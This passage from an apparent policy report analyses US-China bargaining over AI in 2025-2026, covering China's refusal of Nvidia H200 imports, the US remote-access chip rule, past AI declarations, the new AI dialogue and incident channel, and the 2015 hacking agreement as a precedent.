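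By early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia gave no reason, and that its licensed sales to China in the previous quarter were $2.4 billion.

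These figures are hard to reconcile. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 chips, which fits the reports of 10,000 for each of several companies. But 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have booked the 600,000 as sales yet, they may belong to intermediaries, or the sources may have exaggerated. In any case, the mainland probably received no more than about 100,000 of the 2 million chips its companies had ordered.

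Chinese companies ordered far more chips than Nvidia could supply, but their own government stopped them. Treasury Secretary Bessent misleadingly blamed "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Why Beijing refused the chips

Fear of espionage doesn't fit Beijing's decision to let leading companies train models on some H200s, which would be strange if officials believed the chips were compromised. Beijing may still have been worried about espionage, and the concern is reasonable, because American lawmakers have proposed building location checks into exported chips and every H200 for China passes through an American testing laboratory.

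Support for Chinese chipmakers is a better explanation. CNA reports that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, the work of running a finished model, and to apply for H200s to train new ones. Chinese chips are weakest in training, so Beijing was letting in American chips roughly where Huawei and its domestic rivals could not yet replace them. Those chipmakers need sales now to fund better chips later, and customers with many H200s would buy less from them. Supporting them is also a security policy, but one that guards against a future embargo rather than spying through American chips.

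Bargaining may explain the timing of China's partial opening in July, two months after Trump and Xi's first summit this year, but it's a poor explanation for China's refusal of the H200s, which has lasted all year. It looked plausible in January, when Trump was preparing to visit Beijing and Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group thought China was holding out for bigger concessions on American technology controls. Since then the two presidents have met three times, Washington has tightened its controls, and most of the H200s are still outside the mainland.

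The American licence terms explain even less. A 25% tariff adds about $6,750 to the price of a chip, and Chinese buyers were willing to pay far more than that. An eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in October, about three times its price a year earlier. The licences did delay the first shipments and restrict the number of buyers. But China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

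The unofficial price also gives a rough upper limit on what the refusal costs. The 600,000 chips would fill 75,000 servers, and each server is worth about 4 million yuan more than it was a year ago. The total is 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion), or 0.2% of China's annual output. The true loss is smaller because prices would fall if so many chips arrived at once. China can afford the loss, but most of it falls on the AI companies that Beijing would depend on in a race.

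The refusal is hard to explain under the pure race account, unless Beijing expects the race to last long enough for Huawei to catch up. The account's defenders can also point out that Chinese laboratories had another way to get American computing power.

### Renting chips abroad

Since 2022, data centres in South-East Asia have rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, which can use them over the internet without importing anything. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies used Blackwell chips to develop their latest models. His claim rests on his own research and needs confirmation,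 but if it is even partly right, keeping the H200 out of the mainland slowed these companies much less than the import figures suggest.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. The new rule, as described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that would give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 of them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, except for American companies that report how the chips are used. The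 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese social network could still rent chips to recommend videos.

The investment bank Jefferies thought the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, though Nvidia expects to sell the affected products to other customers. If Jefferies is right, sales through the overseas route were worth several times as much as licensed sales to China itself.

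China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with its rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors, and complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Neither ministry announced a specific countermeasure.

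The rule makes Beijing's choice harder. If rented computing is no longer available and Beijing still leaves the chips in Hong Kong, it will be giving up AI progress that its companies cannot easily get elsewhere, which would be strong evidence against the pure race account. If it lets the chips in, it was probably willing to refuse them only while its laboratories were renting computing abroad.

American controls may also make some future agreements harder to enforce. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied, or "forked", language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to build on them. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States, a difference of one extra copy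 per project every seven or eight weeks. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the increase, but the controls do give Chinese developers a reason to prefer open-weight models, which neither government could recall if a later agreement required it.

### Rare earths, travel bans and a blocked sale

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced much broader rules, including case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. It suspended the October rules a few weeks later as part of a truce with Washington.

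By May 2025 China's exports of rare-earth magnets had fallen to about a quarter of their level a year earlier, and some foreign carmakers had stopped production lines. China had been earning roughly $3 billion a year from these magnets. A full year at May's rate would have cost it about $2.2 billion, less than 0.1% of its total exports. Beijing gave up very little income and did a lot of damage to others, so the export controls are weak evidence that it puts security above income. The larger cost may come later, as buyers pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. This gives foreign buyers a strong reason to keep looking for other suppliers.

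Controls on people may cost more, though nobody has measured how much. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain them to gain leverage. This went further than the restrictions at DeepSeek, where some employees had handed in their passports. Researchers who can't travel miss conferences, job offers and potential investors, and a few of the best may leave China for good before the controls reach them.

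Beijing has also been willing to block the sale of a company to a foreign buyer. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. That December Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The Chinese commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026, and the authorities reportedly barred two founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. The founders and early investors, several of them Chinese, stood to lose most of the money. As with the platform crackdown, the effect on other investors is probably the bigger loss. A venture capitalist who cannot count on selling a Chinese start-up to a foreign buyer will pay less for a share of it.

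Beijing accepted losses in these cases to keep AI skills and technology under its control. Like its guarding of DeepSeek, this fits either account. The travel limits would also hinder joint research on AI safety, which needs scientists who can meet and talk freely.

### What the military buys

The strongest spending evidence for the race account comes from the armed forces, which do not need AI to pay for itself. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET, draws on more than 66,000 procurement records that military units and state-owned arms companies published in 2020, including 343 contracts for AI equipment. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and tools for intelligence analysis, maintenance and electronic warfare. From these contracts, the paper estimates that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which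 it describes as broadly comparable with American military spending on AI at the time.

Neither slow growth nor worry about unemployment would make Beijing give up this work. The study therefore supports one important part of the race account, that China competes with the United States in military AI and will go on doing so. It doesn't show a rush to AGI, since the spending was about 0.9% of the official defence budget and the equipment was for particular tasks. However, the records leave out secret programmes and predate both ChatGPT and the American chip controls, so current spending could be much higher.

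Many of the 273 suppliers in the study were young private companies, and only 22 appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists. A later CSET study of 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 also found many civilian companies and universities among the winners. This would make any agreement that limits military AI but not civilian AI hard to verify, because an inspector could not easily tell which of a supplier's work was for the military.

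### What trade offers Beijing

Beijing has an economic reason to keep talking to Washington even while it refuses American chips. Exports have been driving China's growth, and new tariffs would hurt factories and their workers. The truce of October 2025 suspended 24% tariffs on each side and left 10% in place, according to *US-China nach dem APEC-Gipfel* (2026), a German investors' report that draws on China Briefing. On 9 November 2026, a day before the truce was due to expire, China in effect extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

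The tariffs that Washington suspended under the truce may be a weaker threat than they look. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and since July Washington has charged 12.5% on Chinese goods under a different law. It could raise tariffs again under that law, but it would need a new legal basis to restore the exact tariffs it suspended.

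At their summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, permanent bodies where officials can settle disputes early. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture is to follow. The two sides are also discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but have not yet agreed on any. If Washington dropped its 12.5% tariff on $30 billion of Chinese goods, importers would save $3.75 billion a year, and Chinese exporters would get only part of that. Even the full $3.75 billion is less than a tenth of the upper estimate of what Beijing gave up by refusing the H200s. A trade benefit of this size could encourage Beijing to attend meetings, but would not persuade it to accept a limit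 that it thought dangerous.

Some analysts think Beijing wants the meetings themselves. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University told HeadTopics that the Party's aim was to drag things out and keep talking. Delay makes sense for a government that expects its position to improve with time. This strategy would also explain why China has bought the soybeans it promised to buy but only a fraction of the other farm goods. A government with that aim would favour an AI dialogue that lasts for years and restricts very little.

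The US Treasury has taken the lead on AI with China, although the public evidence for this is mostly indirect. Bessent announced the November understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions and has been the main official explaining the talks. His department and the National Security Council also directed the writing of the new chip rule. Because he is also a principal trade negotiator, he could offer Beijing a package that covers tariffs, chips and AI safety. The drawback is that he would have to handle a dispute over any one of these while also being responsible for the other two.

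### Whether AI limits have been traded for trade benefits

The US and Chinese governments have repeatedly bargained over the materials and chips that AI needs. A case in which either accepted a limit on AI itself in return for an economic benefit would be stronger evidence that they could reach an agreement on AI.

| Date | What Washington did | What Beijing did | A limit on AI in return for a trade benefit? |
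|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Licensed more exports of rare-earth magnets | No |
| October–November 2025 | Suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries | Suspended its October rare-earth rules | No |
| December 2025 | Allowed H200 sales after a summit and lobbying by Huang | Announced nothing in return, then restricted imports | No |
| November 2026 | Tightened chip limits days before a summit | Extended the trade truce, then agreed that humans should stay involved in military AI decisions | No known link |

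The clearest exchange came in the summer of 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said openly that the H20 had been part of the deal on magnets. He may also have delayed limits on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that he did so to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The H200 is less clearly linked to trade. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* places Trump's decision to approve the chip after both his 2025 summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, so the approval may have been as much a favour to Nvidia as an offer to China.

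None of these cases shows Beijing accepting limits on AI in exchange for trade benefits. The two governments could have made promises privately, and neither would be keen to admit trading a safety measure for soybean purchases. But they have publicised many other bargains, so if they regularly made such exchanges, there would probably be some evidence of it.

In November 2026 the AI talks continued despite a serious dispute over chips. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* had warned that the dispute might affect the first official dialogue on AI safety. Three days after Washington published its rule, Xi met Trump and agreed to the military understanding. Beijing evidently didn't make that understanding conditional on chips. But the understanding required little of either side, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington asked for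 a larger concession while tightening its controls.

Future negotiators could try an explicit trade, such as offering China chips in exchange for safety tests on its best models. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that finished chips would be a weaker reward than Americans tend to assume. Beijing wants its own chip industry, so it would place more value on relief from the controls on chipmaking equipment, but Washington would be much more reluctant to offer that.

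Tying AI agreements to trade would also expose them to every trade dispute. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the unfinished tariff deal, changing politics in Washington and the chip limits among the threats to the détente. If a truce comes up for renewal every two months and has a 90% chance of surviving each time, it has a 53% chance of lasting a year. An incident channel that depended on the truce would be no more likely to last, and the two governments might find it closed during the kind of crisis they had built it for.

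## What Beijing has agreed to on AI, and what it has refused

China has signed most of the general declarations on AI proposed by other governments. It has been more cautious about texts that concern its armed forces or could lead to limits on particular models. None of its commitments so far has required it to give up much income or allow outside inspections. Its signatures are therefore less useful as evidence than what it omits from its own accounts and whether it attends the next meeting.

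### Declarations before 2026

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the summit's declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on identifying the risks. Each country remained free to choose its own policies, so signing did not require China to sacrifice growth or control. Beijing has done roughly what it promised. For example, it nominated an expert to the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, which the summit commissioned to survey the evidence. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on testing models before release. China was not among them, but Britain had reserved that session for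 like-minded countries, so China's absence does not count as a refusal.

The follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 is a better example of a refusal. Chinese officials attended but did not sign the ministers' statement, in which 27 countries and the EU promised to help define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Like the Bletchley declaration, the statement was not binding. But any limit on frontier models would need such thresholds, and Beijing chose not to help define them.

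| Text | China | United States | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | AI risks exist; countries should study them together |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Co-sponsored | Drafted | Principles for civilian AI |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Work towards thresholds for severe risk |
| UN resolution on AI capacity, July 2024 | Drafted | Co-sponsored | Help for developing countries |
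| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Steps for responsible military use |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |

China accepted the texts about principles and development but did not join the two that came closest to constraining its laboratories or its armed forces. The United States signed everything under President Joe Biden but has been less willing to sign under Trump. China's better signing record in 2025 reflects the content of the Paris statement more than a greater willingness to cooperate.

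Beijing agreed to official talks with Washington on AI, and the two governments held the first round, which lasted one day, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese side about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the talks "a pivotal step" and attributes the lack of further talks to the second Trump administration, which never put the planned second round on the agenda. This is only part of the explanation, because eight months had already passed without a second round when Trump took office.

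In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same statement. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China to match it, so Beijing changed its position. It probably gave up very little by doing so. The leadership's concern for its own control favoured an agreement, because an AI system able to launch missiles would take the most important military decision in China away from Xi, and the Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces.

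Outsiders cannot tell whether either country has kept this promise, since neither opens its nuclear command system to the other. The promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the AI that might sort radar data or recommend targets beforehand. If such a system wrongly reported an attack and gave a president six minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but the false warning and short deadline would constrain it.

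Beijing's own proposals focus more on development than on limits. In July 2025, at an annual conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in the city. The plan covers shared infrastructure, open-source software, technical standards and help for poorer countries. It also calls for risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats, but sets no limits on what anyone may build. At the following year's conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

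All this is good for Chinese growth, because countries that adopt Chinese standards are likely to buy Chinese systems. Beijing gives up no control either, because the host of an organisation usually has a large say in how it works. The proposal would be better evidence of restraint if Washington had accepted it and Beijing had been forced to share decisions with its rival. That was never likely, since the Trump administration rejects international bodies that try to govern AI.

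### Strategic stability, in two versions

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed on a name for the relationship they wanted. They would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Xi usually adds "respect" before "fairness" and "reciprocity", as he did again in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

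Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the agreement and finds that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted "a doctrine". For the Americans, stability mostly meant fewer surprises in trade. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's version also required each side to keep competition within "proper limits", respect the other's system and path of development, and observe China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, which the White House text didn't mention.

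This difference affects AI in two ways. If respecting China's system is part of the bargain, Beijing can call a demand for inspectors in its data centres a breach of strategic stability. A dispute unrelated to AI could also end the dialogue. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. Xi told Trump in November 2026 to do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, so this could happen again.

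Beijing has an economic motive for this sort of stability. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that the leadership, facing economic troubles at home, wants to extend the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and gain time. It therefore has reason to keep Trump's goodwill, and talks on AI are a fairly painless way to do so. But a government that wants time to catch up has less reason to accept limits that would still apply after it caught up.

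*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed at the May summit to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, which China's foreign ministry confirmed four days after Trump left. Bessent went further on American television. In remarks that Fudan University quotes, he promised a protocol of best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Beijing did not repeat his description. Keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals suits both governments and restricts neither, except that it is hard to reconcile with China's practice of publishing its best models for anyone to download.

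The summit came soon after Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first took the model for American hype or a pretext for restrictions. They then began to worry that American companies might build such systems and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives China "a real incentive" to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. She also expects China to push forward with AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead. Fear for its economy and public order can therefore lead Beijing to negotiate without making it want to slow AI development.

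### Two accounts of the September agreement

The AI dialogue that the presidents promised in May took four months to start. Chinese and American negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before and at the start of Xi's state visit, and exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI. China's commerce ministry counts this as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. It was the two countries' first official exchange on AI in more than two years. Beijing had therefore kept its May promise, although trade negotiators handled the dialogue on both sides.

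The US and Chinese governments published their accounts of the summit within a day of each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the passages on AI side by side. The American text comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
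| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "Exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026"; the commerce ministry says before the end of the month |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |

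The passages match almost clause for clause, so officials probably settled the text in advance but could not agree on the name. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and that everyone could "seek consensus in light of the latest situation". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

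The name may cause some trouble later, because most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that may not exist for years. A Chinese official who didn't want to report an accident could say that no superintelligence was involved, while an American could object that Beijing's "AI incidents" include a fake video of a politician. The two sides could quickly settle this by agreeing on a list of examples, if they wanted to.

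Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. As written, the agreement does not hurt China's economic growth. It might reduce Beijing's control somewhat, because a warning about a Chinese model would reveal a failure at a Chinese company, but Beijing would decide when to send one.

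At the September summit, the two governments also promised to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but a misjudged AI system would do the most harm in a military crisis. The promise also involves the armed forces, which trade officials can't bind.

### The military understanding in Shenzhen

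Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

Xinhua's account is more general. As Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays it, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Rediff (2026) presents both versions, and only the American one mentions the military.

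Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. Human control of all AI includes human control of weapons, and the Chinese government has not publicly contradicted Bessent. Both governments put the promise about nuclear weapons in writing after the Lima meeting, but the wider promise rests on Bessent's account in a television interview. If a Chinese commander later used an autonomous weapon, Beijing could say it had never agreed to anything so specific.

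Bessent's two sentences also differ from each other. The first requires a person to take part in every military decision that involves AI, while the second lets AI act alone unless the action is major. Warships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. The first sentence would forbid AI from firing such a gun on its own, and the second would probably allow it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments haven't decided what counts as a major action or how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor the arrangement.

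China has long preferred narrow promises on autonomous weapons. At UN talks in 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It later defined the unacceptable kind so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One condition was that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started. An army could accept such a ban and keep building nearly everything it had planned. Procurement records from 2020 show Chinese units buying autonomous vehicles, which is compatible with all these promises.

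How much Beijing would give up therefore depends on which of Bessent's statements applies. Requiring human approval only for major operations would suit a Party that distrusts independent commanders and would trust independent machines even less. Requiring a human operator for every drone would be a real sacrifice, especially if American forces might jam the link between the drone and its operator.

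### The November round and the December summit

By 21 November, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on 17 November, and reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. When Bessent listed the trip's achievements three days later, the account AsiaOne carried included the military understanding but no session of the dialogue. Under the commerce ministry's deadline, the two sides still had until the end of the month.

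They had opportunities to hold it earlier. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads the dialogue for China, spoke to Bessent by video in early November. *Bessent and He Lifeng discuss US-China trade relations* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes the call as a discussion of trade and doesn't mention AI. On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the first exchange with some technical content, but China has not publicly confirmed that it will happen.

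Officials may have talked about AI in Shenzhen and may later call those talks the November round. Meeting the deadline that way should count for less than holding a meeting with specialists. Missing it altogether would show that the dialogue is a low priority when other business is pressing, as it was after Geneva. It wouldn't prove bad faith, since Washington had tightened its chip rules on 16 November.

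Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will probably take up much of their time. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. Whether the plan gives AI its own section, with dates and named officials, will be a better indication of Beijing's intentions than another sentence about human control.

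### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Beijing responded to the American calls to slow frontier AI in September 2026 by attacking their motives. The foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering, and state media took the same line. State media had been making similar accusations for some time. In June, People's Daily Online (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation".

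The ministry was answering Amodei, who wanted to keep the chip controls. It didn't say what China would think of a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, and no government had offered one. Trump had dismissed the fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Beijing dismissed them as a trick to help the United States, and both may sincerely believe what they said.

Before Xi arrived, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Beijing has not said so. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Xi spoke at the White House of a "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and, in his meeting with Trump, proposed working together against "misuse or malicious use". Xi did not accept or rule out a slowdown in either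 statement. After the visit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

There is no record of China refusing an official American proposal to limit frontier models, because Washington hasn't made one. This is a weakness in both the pure race account and the priorities account, whose predictions about such limits remain untested. Beijing has shown that it won't volunteer limits. It could have answered Amodei with a counter-offer of equal limits and relief from chip controls, which would have embarrassed Washington with little downside for Beijing. It complained instead, perhaps because it worried that someone would accept such an offer.

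### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

China's AI commitments are too recent or too vague to show whether Beijing keeps its word when doing so is against its interests. An earlier agreement on hacking is a better test. For years before 2015, American companies and officials accused Chinese military hackers of stealing designs, pricing information and negotiating plans and passing them to Chinese firms. The two governments set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013, but China suspended it in May 2014 after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers.

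In the weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets, and Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records a general agreement to "constructively manage our differences", which is similar to the language the two governments use now. The agreement on hacking was more specific, with both governments promising not to carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer to give their companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help, hold regular meetings of ministers and set up a hotline.

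The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could still steal the plans of an American fighter jet for the air force, but it could not steal the plans of an airliner for a state-owned manufacturer. This made the agreement easier to sign but much harder to check, because the two cases differ in the purpose of the theft, and investigators can usually see that a theft happened but not what it was for.

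The ministers met, and the deal seemed successful at first, but the fall in intrusions from China had begun before it. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the number of intrusions it could attribute to groups in China had dropped from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 that May. The decline began in 2014, over a year before the two presidents made their deal, and continued through the summer of 2015, when sanctions seemed close.

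Analysts therefore disagree about the cause. Supporters of the agreement credit American pressure. They argue that the criminal charges made hacking embarrassing, the threat of sanctions made it economically risky, and the deal gave Xi a dignified way to stop. Others point to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made military hackers who stole secrets for companies on the side an obvious target. On this account, he was restoring his own control and would have curbed the hacking without American pressure. A third possibility is that the hacking continued but moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding.

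Hackers getting better at hiding can explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it. If FireEye detected half of all intrusions in 2013 and only a quarter in 2016, the 60 known cases in 2013 would imply 120 real ones and the 10 in 2016 would imply 40, which is still a fall of two thirds. Better hiding could explain the whole decline only if hackers had become six times harder to catch in those three years.

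The improvement didn't last. By late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. That December, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from dozens of technology companies in association with the Ministry of State Security. Britain and other allies also accused China of breaking its promise. Beijing denied it, as it had always denied the hacking. By then Washington and Beijing were in a trade war, and the threat of sanctions could no longer deter much, since the Trump administration was imposing tariffs anyway.

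Beijing curbed hacking that had economic value, at least in part and for about two years, which shows that its promises can change its behaviour. But it did so under a specific threat, and at a time when the change also helped Xi to discipline the army. When relations soured and companies came under pressure to replace American technology, Beijing had less reason for restraint and the hacking returned. An AI promise that conflicts with self-reliance would probably fail in the same way, but Beijing is more likely to keep one that also strengthens the Party's control over Chinese laboratories.

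### Cheap talk or first steps

Critics think most of the AI agreements are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making the statement and nobody can hold the speaker to it. A country racing for AGI could happily sign up to a human-control promise without monitoring, an incident channel without a definition of an incident, and a dialogue that might not meet in the month it was due. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found after the May summit that strategic competition "remains unchanged" and that future meetings would be about testing commitments and limiting risks.

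The number of agreements Beijing has made is weak evidence of its priorities. Using the same invented odds as for a speech about responsible AI, a government bent on winning has an 80% chance of making each promise, and one with other priorities has a 95% chance. Five independent promises would raise the chance that Beijing has other priorities from 50% to 70%. But the promises aren't independent, because a government that has decided to look responsible will make all five whatever its real aim, so the chance stays close to the 54% that a single speech gives.

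Those who see the agreements as first steps don't claim that the texts restrain anyone. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks. Liu values the trade and investment boards created in May more than any purchase of soybeans or aircraft, because a standing body gives both sides a "repeatable bargaining table". In DigiChina's forum, the sociologist Junmin Wang makes the more modest claim that such institutions may not increase trust but could stop either side from surprising the other.

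The Cold War is the usual precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, signed a treaty against most nuclear tests that August, and accepted the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. But they had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and had just come close to nuclear war over Cuba, so fear of such a war led to both the hotline and the later agreements, rather than the hotline leading to the others. People also tend to forget the dialogues that led nowhere, such as the US–China cyber working group of 2013, which China walked out of after about ten months.

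The critics are right about the content of the agreements so far, but Beijing has been careful about what it puts in writing. It stayed out of the Seoul statement on thresholds, held off on the nuclear pledge for two years, and left the military out of its account of Shenzhen. Its officials would have had no reason for this care if they thought the wording would never matter. They seem to expect others to hold them to what they write, or at least quote it back at them, so their written promises are a little more informative than they would be if Beijing were willing to sign anything.

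Beijing has readily accepted texts that let it judge its own models and weapons, but has avoided those that would help outsiders judge them. A government anxious about control would behave this way, but so would one that was racing for the lead in AI and wanted to hide its progress. If Beijing warned other countries about a dangerous Chinese model before they found out, that would be much better evidence that it was worried about control than another joint statement. A government that cared only about winning would have strong reasons not to send such a warning, since it would embarrass a national champion and show the Americans what Chinese laboratories could do.

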